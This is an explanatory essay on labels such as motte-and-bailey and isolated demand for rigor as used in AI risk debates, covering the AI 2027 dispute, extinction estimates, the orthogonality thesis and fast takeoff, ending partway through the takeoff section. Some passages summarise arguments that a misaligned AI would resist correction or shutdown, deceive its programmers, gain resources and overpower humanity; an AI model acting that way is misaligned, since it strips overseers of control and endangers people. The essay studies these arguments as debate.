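# Rationalist labels for bad arguments in AI risk debates

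## What the labels are and which AI claims they are used on

People who argue online about the dangers of AI use short names for common faults in argument, chiefly motte-and-bailey, isolated demand for rigor, fully general counterargument and Chesterton's fence. Most of these names spread through a group of blogs about clear thinking. Skeptics and people who expect AI to end in disaster are about equally quick to use them against each other.

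The label "isolated demand for rigor" came up in a 2025 dispute over AI 2027, a scenario published that spring by a team of forecasters, in which AI overtakes its makers within a few years. On June 19, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized in detail the calculations behind the scenario's dates in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (2025), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the substance but wrote that titotal could have left the word "bad" out of the title. He thought the title served to lower the scenario's standing and did little to help anyone assess it. A commenter replied, "Come on, this is such an isolated demand for rigor."

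The commenter meant that Mowshowitz was holding a critic to a rule he had not applied to the people criticized. In the commenter's view, the AI 2027 team had also wanted to raise the prestige of its views, and had used storytelling and a publicity campaign to do it. The commenter was "maybe 95% sure" that Mowshowitz had never seriously faulted the team for that. Further down the thread, the commenter explained that Mowshowitz should apply the rule to everyone or stop applying it, and that this was not an accusation that AI 2027 had done anything wrong.

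### The rationalist community and its blogs

The thread ran on LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. LessWrong is the center of what its members call the rationalist community, along with Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten) and several smaller sites. Members write about probability, cognitive bias and how to change one's mind, and many write about AI.

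The two interests both trace back to Yudkowsky. He started out trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most mental work. Transformer's *Book Review* (2025) recounts that he came to think such a system could be very hard to control and possibly deadly, and turned to safety research and to warning others. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he wrote his essays on reasoning partly to prepare readers for the argument about AI. For years, the people who collected names for bad arguments and the people who argued about AI risk were largely the same. This history fits one reader's impression, given in the older, undated post *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, that the subject hardly ever came up outside LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, and that even Mowshowitz wrote very few posts about it.

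The audience has since grown enormously, but blogs are still important to the dispute. One reason is that the case for alarm has no canonical statement. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to people who say that their company's work will destroy the world, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that they can find no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites the AI safety community, only a central figure in Yudkowsky. Critics therefore often have to respond to blog posts and the comments under them. The people whose arguments are being discussed tend to take part there too. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led AI 2027, commented on Mowshowitz's post to correct what it said about his own forecast. As recently as autumn 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate on AI and wrote an open letter instead. Alexander went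 through Pinker's four arguments against superintelligence on his blog, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

### The four labels

- Chesterton's fence is the rule that one should not remove an arrangement before knowing why somebody put it there; the English writer G. K. Chesterton stated it in his 1929 book *The Thing*.
- A motte-and-bailey is the practice of holding a bold claim when unchallenged, retreating to a modest one under attack and then returning to the bold one; the philosopher Nicholas Shackel described it in work dated 2003 and 2005.
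- A fully general counterargument is an objection that a person could raise against any conclusion, true or false, and that therefore tells nothing about the one at hand; the term goes back to an essay by Yudkowsky from 2007.
- An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard of proof applied to a claim one dislikes and not to comparable claims one accepts; Alexander named it on Slate Star Codex in 2014.

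Rationalist bloggers invented only half of these labels. They took "motte-and-bailey" from academic philosophy and "Chesterton's fence" from a book of essays more than ninety years old, and popularized both among people who hadn't read the originals.

### How they differ from textbook fallacies

Logic textbooks distinguish formal from informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is an error in the logical structure of a single argument. For example, someone might argue that a safe system would pass its tests, that this system has passed its tests, and that it is therefore safe. The conclusion does not follow, because an unsafe system might pass too. A reader can see this without knowing who made the argument or what they said earlier.

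Informal fallacies depend on content or context. For example, someone who attacks a straw man, a weak position that the opponent does not hold, may refute that position flawlessly. Only a reader who knows the opponent's real view can spot the fault.

The labels describe conduct over time, across speakers or across topics, so the sentence being criticized seldom contains the evidence. To show a motte-and-bailey, the accuser needs at least a bold statement and a modest one from the same party, and some sign that the party returns to the bold one once the criticism stops. If the two statements come from different members of a movement, the accuser may only have found two people who disagree. To show an isolated demand for rigor, the accuser needs a comparable claim that the accused held to a lower standard. The fully general counterargument is the closest to a textbook fallacy because the fault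 lies in the form of the objection itself, but the accuser still has to test that form on other conclusions, including some known to be true. Chesterton's fence is a rule rather than a fallacy. It requires reformers to learn why something exists before they change it, so whether they have broken it depends on what they know.

The quarrel over titotal's headline shows how much work it can take to test a charge of double standards. Mowshowitz's complaint about the word "bad" was not evidence of one. Any evidence lay in what he had or had not written about AI 2027, and the commenter who accused him offered only a confident guess about that. Someone who had helped make AI 2027 replied that the cases were not comparable, because its title did not use anything as crude as the word "bad", and dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, had commented on its drafts. Another participant then proposed a narrower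 rule, that writers in these circles may try to change an idea's standing but should not announce the verdict in a title. This was a much better thing to argue about than whether Mowshowitz was biased, because it could be checked. The accuser looked through Astral Codex Ten and well-regarded LessWrong posts, found that the titles mostly followed the rule, and reported a partial change of mind, while doubting that the rule held outside rationalist writing.

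Even a well-founded charge of inconsistency does not settle the original dispute. The philosopher Douglas Walton treated arguments as moves in a dialogue with rules. On his account of fallacies, pointing out an opponent's inconsistency is sometimes a fair move, because it can expose a real weakness and shift the burden of proof back. It becomes a fallacy when it serves only to evade the opponent's argument. If Mowshowitz had been as inconsistent as the commenter supposed, titotal's title might still have been a poor one, and the calculations in AI 2027 would have been no better or worse.

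### What people claim about AI, from weak to strong

Whether an accusation of bad argument is fair often depends on which claim about AI the accused is defending. The weakest claim is that AI could be dangerous, which many people who dismiss talk of extinction accept. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* treats a machine takeover as a science-fiction trope, but it says AI can certainly be dangerous, for example in the design of deadly viruses, and favors government-mandated standards for the more powerful systems.

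A firmer version includes extinction among the dangers. Its best-known wording is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) points out that the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction anywhere from one in a hundred to near certainty can sincerely sign it.

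A much bolder claim is that catastrophe is likely. Far fewer people hold it than one might infer from the length of the signature list, and the figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports the figures for the expert survey, Hinton and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The lowest figure in the table comes from the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, and the highest from MIRI.

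| Whose estimate | Probability | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | Extinction or radical disempowerment through misaligned AI | None |
| AI experts surveyed in 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | Someone achieves superintelligence |
| Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 30 years | No strong regulation |
| Amodei | 10–25% | AI goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | None given |
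| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% | Extinction | No aggressive policy response in the near term |

Even one person's estimates can vary a lot. Hinton also said in an April 2024 question-and-answer session that he thinks the existential threat is above 50%.

Bentham's Bulldog gets the 2.6% figure by combining five guesses. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough by default, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training does not, 60% that an alarming near miss leads people to shut the systems down in time, and 20% that even a hostile AI could not defeat humanity. Disaster occurs only if none of the five happens, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.026. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objects that this calculation commits the "multiple stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's term for splitting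 an event into so many steps that almost anything comes out improbable. Although Bentham's Bulldog thinks disaster is unlikely, he agrees with Harms that the risk is among the most urgent problems. He calls a risk of one in fifty insane and wants the world to do far more to prevent it.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The strongest claim is that building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in every field) with anything like present methods would almost certainly lead to catastrophe. This is the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a book for general readers by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president.

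MIRI argues in a separate introduction that AI progress will not stop at the human level. A system that can finish long, difficult tasks has to keep pursuing its goal despite obstacles, as a chess program does without any feelings about winning. Today's developers train a system until it behaves well where they can observe it, but they cannot reliably give it a particular goal or check which goal it has, so the goal will probably be wrong. Human attempts to correct the system or switch it off would then be obstacles to that goal, and resources that people need would be useful for it. Developers would be facing a system strong enough to win such a conflict for the first time, and they could not learn from a failed first attempt.

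Each step is open to dispute. Lawfare's review calls the thesis unproven and says it depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Bentham's Bulldog finds his safeguards at much the same points.

Both supporters and critics of the book misstate its thesis, which is conditional and carries no date. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and Harms speaks of conditional doom and conditional hope. Harms also notes that they regard the title claim as an easy call and the question of how soon anyone will build superintelligence as a hard one. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) misses both points when it says that the book and AI 2027 assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy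 humanity or render it obsolete within the next decade. This summary is too strong on timing even for AI 2027, since a footnote on its front page says that its authors' median dates fall somewhat later than the scenario.

Harms also distinguishes between a claim and how confident readers should be in it, though this distinction is harder to maintain. In his view, the book argues that everyone would die, but not that readers should be more than 90% confident of it. He thinks a short introductory book could not justify such confidence, and that a newcomer who came away with it would be making a mistake. The distinction is logically correct, but the book's title has no "probably" in it, and MIRI itself publishes a figure above 90%. Critics who ask whether the evidence supports near-certainty are therefore responding to something MIRI has said.

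Not everyone who worries about AI endorses the strongest claim about its risks. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) describes a split between MIRI and "incrementalists", who prefer a moderate, cautious message that keeps academics, companies and governments listening. Alexander says each camp honestly believes its own message and also thinks it is better publicity. When an incrementalist says that AI might cause a catastrophe and Yudkowsky says that it will, they may simply disagree.

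### Extinction and disempowerment

In these debates, "doom" can mean that everyone dies, or that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems. *Levels of Doom*, a LessWrong post, attributes much of the misunderstanding between the two sides to this ambiguity. A common objection to Yudkowsky is that an AI might care about humanity just enough to keep some people alive. This objection addresses his prediction of extinction but not most of his reasoning about loss of control. Some people also think a future run by benevolent machines would be acceptable, and an argument that groups it with extinction will not persuade them.

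The ambiguity also affects the estimates in the table. Only Hinton's and MIRI's are for extinction alone. Bentham's Bulldog and the surveyed experts also count disempowerment, so their figures for everyone dying can be no higher than 2.6% and 5% and are presumably lower. Their estimates are therefore further from the claim in the book's title than they appear. The phrase "doom claim" is most useful for the bolder positions as a group, which hold that advanced AI will probably or almost certainly kill humanity or permanently disempower it, not just that it might.

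## What counts as a motte-and-bailey

In a motte-and-bailey castle, the motte was a mound with a stone tower on top, and the bailey was the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. The defenders could hold the ditch against a few raiders. When a larger force came, they withdrew to the tower, which was dark and damp but very hard to take. Once the attackers gave up, the defenders moved back to the bailey, which was the land they wanted.

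Nicholas Shackel thought that some philosophers defended their theories in much the same way. The bailey stands for a position that its supporters want but can barely defend, and the motte for a safe position that they don't much care about and fall back on only under pressure. He presented the idea in *Two Rhetorical Manoeuvres*, a paper for a conference at the University of Windsor in May 2003, and set it out at length two years later in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*. His targets were postmodernists, among whom he counted Michel Foucault, Richard Rorty and sociologists of knowledge such as David Bloor. In his view, they all held that rationality is whatever people make it, so it cannot objectively constrain what anyone believes.

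### Shackel's case against Foucault

Foucault wrote that truth is already power and that intellectuals should look for a new politics of truth. He also wrote that readers should understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel suggests replacing "truth" with this definition in the exciting passages. The passages then make the much duller claim that power affects how a society produces statements. Few people would dispute that, and it is no longer a claim about truth.

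A defender might answer that Foucault was offering a theory of truth and had not simply redefined the word. Shackel replies with a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski. Any theory of truth has to imply that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Suppose a statement is true if and only if a society's procedures have produced it. Such procedures in the ancient world produced the statement that the sun revolves around the earth, so the theory implies that the statement was true at the time. By Tarski's condition, the sun therefore revolved around the earth. Since the sun did not revolve around the earth, the theory is false.

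Foucault's remarks are therefore either dull or false, depending on how one reads them. Shackel accuses him of defending himself with the redefinition when a critic presses him, and says that he and his followers afterwards go back to talking about truth.

### Doctrines and fallacies

When the term spread beyond philosophy in 2014, some people called the motte-and-bailey a fallacy, and others called it equivocation, which means using one word in two senses as if they were the same. Shackel rejected both descriptions that year. He uses "fallacy" to mean an invalid argument, and a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of propositions, some bold and some safe, rather than an argument.

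A motte-and-bailey need not rest on equivocation. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* includes the example of a quack who says his treatment cures cancer. When shown evidence that it does not work, he says that people need hope and that even a placebo can help them feel cared for. He has switched from claiming to cure people to claiming to comfort them, but no word has changed its meaning.

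Equivocation explains the simplest cases, which Shackel calls Troll's Truisms. These are ambiguous statements that are trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on another. His example is "morality is socially constructed". This sounds as if it means that nothing is right or wrong except by a society's own standards. But it can also mean only that our beliefs about right and wrong are socially constructed, which in some sense they obviously are, since we acquire many of them through language. The speaker gets attention for the first claim while having to defend only the second.

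People who defend a doctrine of this kind can easily commit a real fallacy, which is to offer arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey. Shackel gives its crudest form as "Motte, therefore Bailey". For example, someone might argue that because people learn their moral beliefs from their society, nothing is really right or wrong. The premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion, since people also learn arithmetic from their society and sums still have right answers.

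Shackel's correction relies on a strict sense of "fallacy". On Walton's dialogue-based account, the retreat and return could count as a fallacy too. Alexander also explains the motte-and-bailey as something a person does, and most people who use the label now seem to mean the conduct. Distinguishing the doctrine from the conduct is still useful because they need different evidence. A critic of a doctrine has to show that its bold parts survive only because its supporters keep falling back on the safe ones, while a critic of a person has to show what that person said and in what order.

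### Conditions for a fair charge

A charge against a person is fair if it meets four conditions:

1. There are two distinct claims, and someone could consistently accept the modest one and reject the bold one.
2. The accused asserts the bold claim when nobody is challenging it.
3. When somebody challenges the bold claim, the accused defends the modest one instead, often as what they meant all along.
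4. Once the challenge has passed, the accused asserts the bold claim again without a new argument for it.

Alexander's quack meets all four conditions, because he goes back to telling less knowledgeable patients that he can cure them. The fourth is the hardest to establish, since the critic has to keep watching after the argument ends. It is also the one accusers are most tempted to skip. A person who returns to the bold claim with better evidence for it has done nothing wrong.

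None of the conditions requires an intent to deceive. Shackel writes of deceit and trickery, but someone can go through the whole cycle in good faith, for example by forgetting how strongly they put a claim last month. An accuser who also wants to call someone dishonest needs more evidence than the pattern itself.

The first condition also excludes people who change their argument but keep their conclusion. In *The motte-and-bailey fallacy*, a forum discussion opened by Jamal (2023), one participant described someone who says it is too late for gun restrictions to do any good. When shown cases where a restriction could have helped, this person replies that owning guns is a right anyway. That may be an evasion, and the participant wondered whether to call it a red herring, but the person opposes restrictions throughout and has not retreated to a milder view of them.

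### Four things that look like one

**Honest concessions.** Suppose the quack admits that his treatment does not cure cancer and now says only that it comforts people. At first, an onlooker cannot tell whether he is conceding honestly or retreating to the motte. That depends on whether he later keeps to the modest claim or returns to the original one. Anyone who accuses him when he first gives way is therefore guessing, unless he has a history of going back. A wrong guess penalizes him for doing what his critics asked.

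A good concession includes an admission that the earlier claim was wrong. Saying "That was all I ever meant" instead can be unfair to people who believed the earlier claim. *Authors have a responsibility to communicate clearly* makes this complaint about writers who later say they were only being sloppy. The person who wrote it spent thousands of hours as a doctoral student proving theorems that now seem misguided, and blames such unclear claims. The post argues that wrong claims should carry some penalty because other people are harmed by them. That seems right, but the penalty is for carelessness, and a writer who never goes back to the wrong claim has not committed a motte-and-bailey.

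**Arguments that start modest and add premises.** Almost every good argument for a surprising conclusion starts with something its audience already accepts. Alexander reports that critics accuse his own community, the rationalists, of a motte-and-bailey. They say rationalists define rationality as whatever helps people achieve their goals, which nobody could object to, and then act as if anyone who accepts this has agreed that everyone should learn Bayesian statistics (a mathematical method for revising beliefs in light of evidence).

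If that is all the rationalists say, the critics are right. But the rationalists can fill the gap with a further premise, that learning Bayesian statistics helps most people achieve their goals. The argument then becomes respectable, and a critic can ask for evidence that the statistics helps. Whether it counts as a motte-and-bailey depends on whether the speaker states the extra premise and defends it separately. The modest claim may be 95% likely, but if the extra premise has only a 30% chance of being true given the modest one, the probability that both are true is about 29%. A speaker who dwells on the modest claim and says little about the extra premise is close to arguing "Motte, therefore Bailey", even if they state every step.

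A coalition can agree on a modest claim without committing a motte-and-bailey, even if some members also hold a bolder one. Suppose doctors, patients' groups and faith healers all sign a statement saying that hospitals should do more to comfort the dying, and some of the healers also believe they can cure cancer. The statement is not a retreat from that belief, since the doctors never held it and the healers may still be defending it openly elsewhere. But a healer who cites the doctors' signatures as support for cures does commit the fallacy, because the doctors endorsed only the modest claim.

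*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a LessWrong post prompted by this worry about short public statements on AI, offers no complete solution. It proposes that people who seek agreement on a simple statement acknowledge the danger and make some effort to counter it. People who accept the statement but fear what may follow should give them some, but not unlimited, slack in return. It also helps if the organizers are open about what else they want, because people who know of a bolder aim can then decline to sign, or sign and say publicly where their agreement stops.

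**Hedged claims that others exaggerate.** The same post quotes at length from *Hedge drift and advanced motte-and-bailey*, an earlier piece about how claims lose their caveats as other people repeat them. A researcher publishes a finding with several qualifications, journalists drop most of them, and even other scientists often omit some. For example, Abraham Maslow presented his hierarchy of needs as somewhat speculative and discussed people who pursue higher needs before they have met all their lower ones. The popular version leaves out the doubt and the exceptions, and readers then criticize Maslow for overlooking them.

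In ordinary hedge drift, the originator never makes the bold claim, so the second condition fails. But *Hedge drift* also describes a deliberate version, in which the originator keeps to the careful claim and lets others spread the exciting one. This is harder to detect than the usual motte-and-bailey because the originator never has to switch between claims. *Hedge drift* argues that even someone who doesn't plan the drift has a duty to try to prevent it if they can expect it and could prevent it fairly easily, and that failing to try comes close to dishonesty.

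How much this duty requires depends on what the originator controls. Researchers usually have a say in the title, summary and press release, but they cannot follow every later retelling. A university department that removes the caveats from its own press release can hardly blame newspapers for omitting them. Signs of a deliberate motte-and-bailey include an author recommending exaggerated accounts or leaving an error uncorrected after someone points it out.

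### When a group shares a doctrine

In public disputes, the bold claim and the modest one often come from different people, so each can truthfully say they never switched. Shackel accepts this as a defense against a charge of fallacy, because a fallacy needs a single argument and different people's remarks do not add up to one, but he does not accept it as a defense of a doctrine. He says people who profess the same doctrine can be criticized for it together. Otherwise, true believers could keep advancing the bailey under cover of colleagues who defend the motte.

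It can be hard to tell when people share a doctrine. Shackel's test is whether they declare adherence to it. This works well for an organization with a written creed. If a party's program contains both claims, a member who endorses the program cannot disown the bold one just because a colleague usually makes it. But many people declare adherence to a name rather than a list of propositions. Alexander's example is feminism, which supporters sometimes define as the belief that women are people and sometimes treat as requiring particular political commitments. Two people who call themselves feminists may therefore disagree about what feminism requires.

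One of Shackel's own early examples lacks evidence that the people it criticizes made the bold claim. In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal revealed that a paper he had published in a cultural studies journal was a parody. The literary theorist Stanley Fish replied on behalf of sociologists of science that of course they believe the world is real, and that what is socially constructed is the vocabulary people use to describe it. Shackel calls this a retreat to the trivial truth, but he takes his wording of the bold claim from Sokal, who was making fun of it. Fish may well have been covering for colleagues who did deny that there is a world independent of us, but a critic has to quote those colleagues to show that. Shackel's next example is stronger because Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann made both claims themselves. They called their book *The Social Construction of Reality* and explained early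 in it that they meant the construction of beliefs.

A group can also produce the pattern without anyone intending it. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes a hypothetical crowd whose members have formed their opinions more or less independently. Some believe the bold claim, some the modest one, and others slight variations. An opponent who argues with all of them will hear the bold claim from one person and the modest one from the next. This feels like arguing with one person who keeps changing position, but there is no such person to tell to stop. The post offers no remedy, since nobody can make the whole crowd agree.

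Fast-growing movements are especially likely to look as if they are using a motte-and-bailey. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* uses the example of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to do good as efficiently as possible with some of their money and time. Its leaders mostly advise supporters to help where they can and still keep other interests. Newcomers who are still working out what they are expected to do may write that living on more than $20,000 a year is basically murder. If newcomers outnumber experienced members, outsiders will mostly hear the newcomers, however careful the leaders are.

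These grounds don't excuse every group, though. A commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* points out that one organization can say outrageous things while a sister organization says sensible things that end up supporting them. For example, the youth wings of Finnish political parties often make more radical claims than the parent parties would, and the commenter thinks this is probably partly deliberate. The two have different names and members, but the parent party benefits from its youth wing and could correct it, which is much better evidence of a shared doctrine than a common label or similar opinions.

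The simplest test for an individual who defends the modest claim is to ask whether they also accept the bold one. If they do, they need to argue for it. If they publicly reject it, they do not share the doctrine, whatever they call themselves, and a critic should direct objections to the bold claim at someone who holds it. Some people will refuse to answer, which is harder to interpret than it may seem.

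### Weak men and the countercharge

People sometimes defend allies they disagree with because they expect outsiders to judge them together. Scott Alexander's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) begins with an argument on Tumblr between two people he calls Alice and Beth. Alice said she hated people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism. Beth objected, even though she had diagnosed herself after careful research and the remark did not apply to her. In Alexander's reading, she expected self-diagnosed people to be judged as a group, regardless of how careful she had been. Someone in her position may decline to criticize the careless members without agreeing with them.

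The essay is about the weak man, a poor and unrepresentative version of a view that a critic treats as if it stood for the whole. Unlike a straw man, it is a version somebody actually holds. Alexander's example is an atheist who argues against religion by describing the Westboro Baptist Church, a small group known for picketing funerals. Such attacks change which examples come to mind when people think of religion. People who have seen a bad argument for religion defeated may also doubt better ones they hear later.

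Alexander still allows critics to object to unrepresentative people. If members of a church keep breaking an atheist's windows, the atheist is entitled to complain about them, even if the complaint makes other believers look bad. But critics must say whose view or conduct they are criticizing. They can fairly attack a bold claim that only a tenth of a movement holds, as long as they don't attribute it to the other nine tenths.

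In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, Alexander credits a friend with the observation that the weak man is the reverse of the motte-and-bailey. Attacking a weak man means replacing a strong position with a weak one that is easier to attack, while a motte-and-bailey replaces a weak position with a strong one that is easier to defend. If one person defends feminism by saying that women are people and another attacks it by denying that all men are terrible, the critic can accuse the defender of a motte-and-bailey, and the defender can accuse the critic of attacking a weak man. Jamal describes the same symmetry between the motte-and-bailey and the straw man, where either the speaker has moved from a bold claim to a safe one or the critic has replaced the speaker's safe claim with a bold one. Someone who joins the discussion late sees both claims and a dispute over which one the speaker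 originally made.

Alexander recommends naming the exact proposition in dispute instead of arguing about the word. A quack who is asked whether alternative medicine is okay can talk about hope, but that doesn't answer the question of whether his treatment cures cancer. Once two people have agreed on which proposition they are debating, any change of subject should be obvious. Alexander thinks that if it is even slightly difficult to tell who is using a motte-and-bailey or attacking a weak man, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier.

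This works well between two people who both want to settle something. It works less well when the movement itself is the subject, as when someone is deciding whether to join it, fund it or give it political power. That person needs to know which claims its members hold and act on, so "feminism" or "effective altruism" may be the right thing to discuss. Which claims are typical is still a fairly exact question. Surveys of members, official documents and spending records can help answer it, and they are better evidence than the movement's worst posts.

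### Whether the diagnosis is fatal

Shackel went too far in claiming that diagnosing a philosophical doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal" because people familiar with the doctrine then see that it survived only by constant switching. How well a position is defended depends on who defends it and what arguments they have. One supporter may only be able to fall back on the obvious claim, while another has a good answer to the same criticism. The bold claim may still be true even if the first supporter defended it badly.

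A secure center with a more doubtful edge is also not a defect in itself. Most philosophical positions consist of some well-supported claims surrounded by guesses and suggestions. People explore new ideas this way, and they may honestly not know where the obvious part ends. The fault is in how someone uses the structure to argue, so a critic cannot find it just by listing a theory's strong and weak claims.

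Shackel refutes Foucault's bold claim with the argument from Tarski's condition, and uses the motte-and-bailey label to explain how the claim could outlast a refutation. Without the argument, the label would show only that Foucault's readers had two claims to consider. Many later users of the label have no such argument and rely on the label itself to refute the bold claim.

The rhetoric scholar Randy Harris objected to the idea at the 2003 conference. In *Commentary on Shackel*, he wrote that Shackel, who accused postmodernists of hiding in their mottes, was "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight". Harris pictured the accuser retreating to a siege engine and bombarding the castle from a distance when he should be arguing about the bold claim in the bailey. Harris wanted critics to read their opponents more charitably and to understand more of a position than attacking it requires.

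This objection has limited force against Shackel's 2005 discussion of Foucault, because he does argue there about what truth is. It has more force against his verdict that postmodernism as a whole is a motte-and-bailey doctrine. He admits that he has no time to defend this verdict in detail and hopes that a few examples will persuade readers who know the rest. He also says that he is offering names for a "vocabulary of dismissal", which is close to what Harris feared.

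A third reply to the charge is that the accuser has mistaken which claim the accused wants people to accept. A defender of effective altruism calls this mistake the "schmotte-and-bailey". He says the movement asks people to make efficiently promoting everyone's good one of the many projects in their lives. Critics respond by attacking utilitarianism, the much more demanding theory that one should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall. When he points out that he was not asking for that, they accuse him of retreating. In Shackel's image, the modest claim is a tower where nobody wants to live, but this defender says he would be satisfied if more people accepted that claim.

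He proposes two tests: whether the proponent is content if you accept only the modest claim, and whether the proponent needs the bold claim to justify what they recommend. The second is more useful to a critic, who can apply it without trusting anyone's account of their own wishes. For example, a person who recommends only choosing an effective charity over a less effective one passes the second test, because that preference does not require utilitarianism. Saying that living on more than $20,000 a year is basically murder fails it, because the modest claim comes nowhere near supporting that conclusion.

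## Motte-and-bailey charges in disputes about AI risk

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it and used it to argue against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically behave well. He pointed out that members of a social species may care about loyalty or reputation, and that an artificial mind need not care about either.

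In 2022, Sasha Cooper argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people use this thesis to support much bolder claims. Cooper identified one motte and two baileys:

- The motte is that unfriendly AI is possible, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- The inner bailey is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- The outer bailey is that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, so AI is extremely unlikely to be friendly.

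The reasoning behind the outer bailey treats an AI's goals as a random draw. If we can't infer an AI's goals from its intelligence, a superintelligent AI could want anything. Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a random draw would almost certainly miss them. But nearly all developers want a system that people can live with, and their efforts may succeed far more often than chance would. A commenter borrowed a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: cars could in principle have any goals, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the goals that real cars will have. Cooper listed nine ways in which intelligence and goals might be related, and found seven of them plausible without claiming that any was likely.

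The word "orthogonal" causes part of the trouble, because many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated". Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the other well-known paper on the thesis, also worded it ambiguously. He first argued that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any final goals. He then offered what he called a weaker thesis, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". Cooper thinks that Armstrong meant very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but that his words more naturally suggest every goal is about equally likely. Armstrong argued only against the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would share a small set of goals. Someone can reject that view and still expect most such superintelligences to be friendly.

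Cooper tried to find out how many people read the thesis the bold way. In one poll, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options that treated the thesis as a claim only about what is possible. Neither result is reliable. Some people in the first poll may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no strict logical implication", and an early comment on the second called the statistical reading clearly false, which probably discouraged others from choosing it. Cooper's best guess was that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis read it the bold way, a range too wide to tell us much.

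The published examples are mixed too. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote that an AI's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's, but he was describing a scenario associated with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, came closer to the outer bailey when he asked why anyone should expect to hit such a small target without a specific reason to think so. He left room for such a reason, and the developers' efforts could be one.

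Cooper's post grew out of conversations in which Cooper doubted that the risk was high and people replied with Bostrom's image of intelligence and motivation as perpendicular axes. This reply is what Shackel calls "Motte, therefore Bailey", because it uses the possibility of unfriendly AI as evidence that unfriendly AI is likely. Cooper is right about the flaw in this argument, but there is little evidence about who makes it. Cooper did not show anyone retreating to the motte and then returning to the bailey, and did not think that Bostrom or Armstrong had meant to mislead.

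A commenter who agreed with Cooper thought Yudkowsky had made the same mistake in a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky had concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem by combining the orthogonality thesis with two other points: that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and deceive their programmers, and that AI might improve very rapidly. The commenter objected that all this was compatible with AI being easy to align, meaning that developers could easily give it the goals they intend. Another participant then quoted Yudkowsky's next sentence, which the first commenter had not seen. It begins "But there are further reasons why the above problem might be difficult to solve". Yudkowsky was building his argument in stages, and the excerpt ended before he had finished it.

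Another commenter defended the inner bailey by arguing that many clever people have worked on alignment for years without finding a general solution they trust, which is some evidence that the problem is hard. This is the right kind of support because, unlike logical possibility, failed attempts bear on how likely success is. The orthogonality thesis is useful against people who think that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it does not answer those who expect AI to be kind because engineers will work hard to make it so.

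### Fast takeoff

In these debates, "takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* explains why its speed matters. If takeoff is fast, the danger may never look more obvious than it does now, so researchers should work on the hard technical problems right away. If it is slow, the world will look very different by then, and building governance and institutions makes more sense.

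People also disagree about what counts as fast. In *Superintelligence*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days and a slow one lasts decades to centuries. One LessWrong commenter expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to transform everything less than two years after people widely understand how to build it, but wasn't sure whether to call that fast. Others judge speed by whether economic growth would suddenly depart from its trend.

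A LessWrong user posted a meme accusing believers in fast takeoff of a motte-and-bailey. One reader liked that it conveyed in five seconds what an essay would have taken five minutes to explain, but worried about rewarding snark, and the poster agreed to publish the essay instead. Another reader asked for an example of someone doing this. The reply was an impression that MIRI's side had done so in conversations MIRI held in 2021, mainly between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected more gradual progress.

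One commenter restated the two claims. The first is that AI will probably take off very fast and use advanced technology to take over. The second is that, if this doesn't happen, regulation will keep AI from transforming the economy before it takes over, so it will still surprise us.

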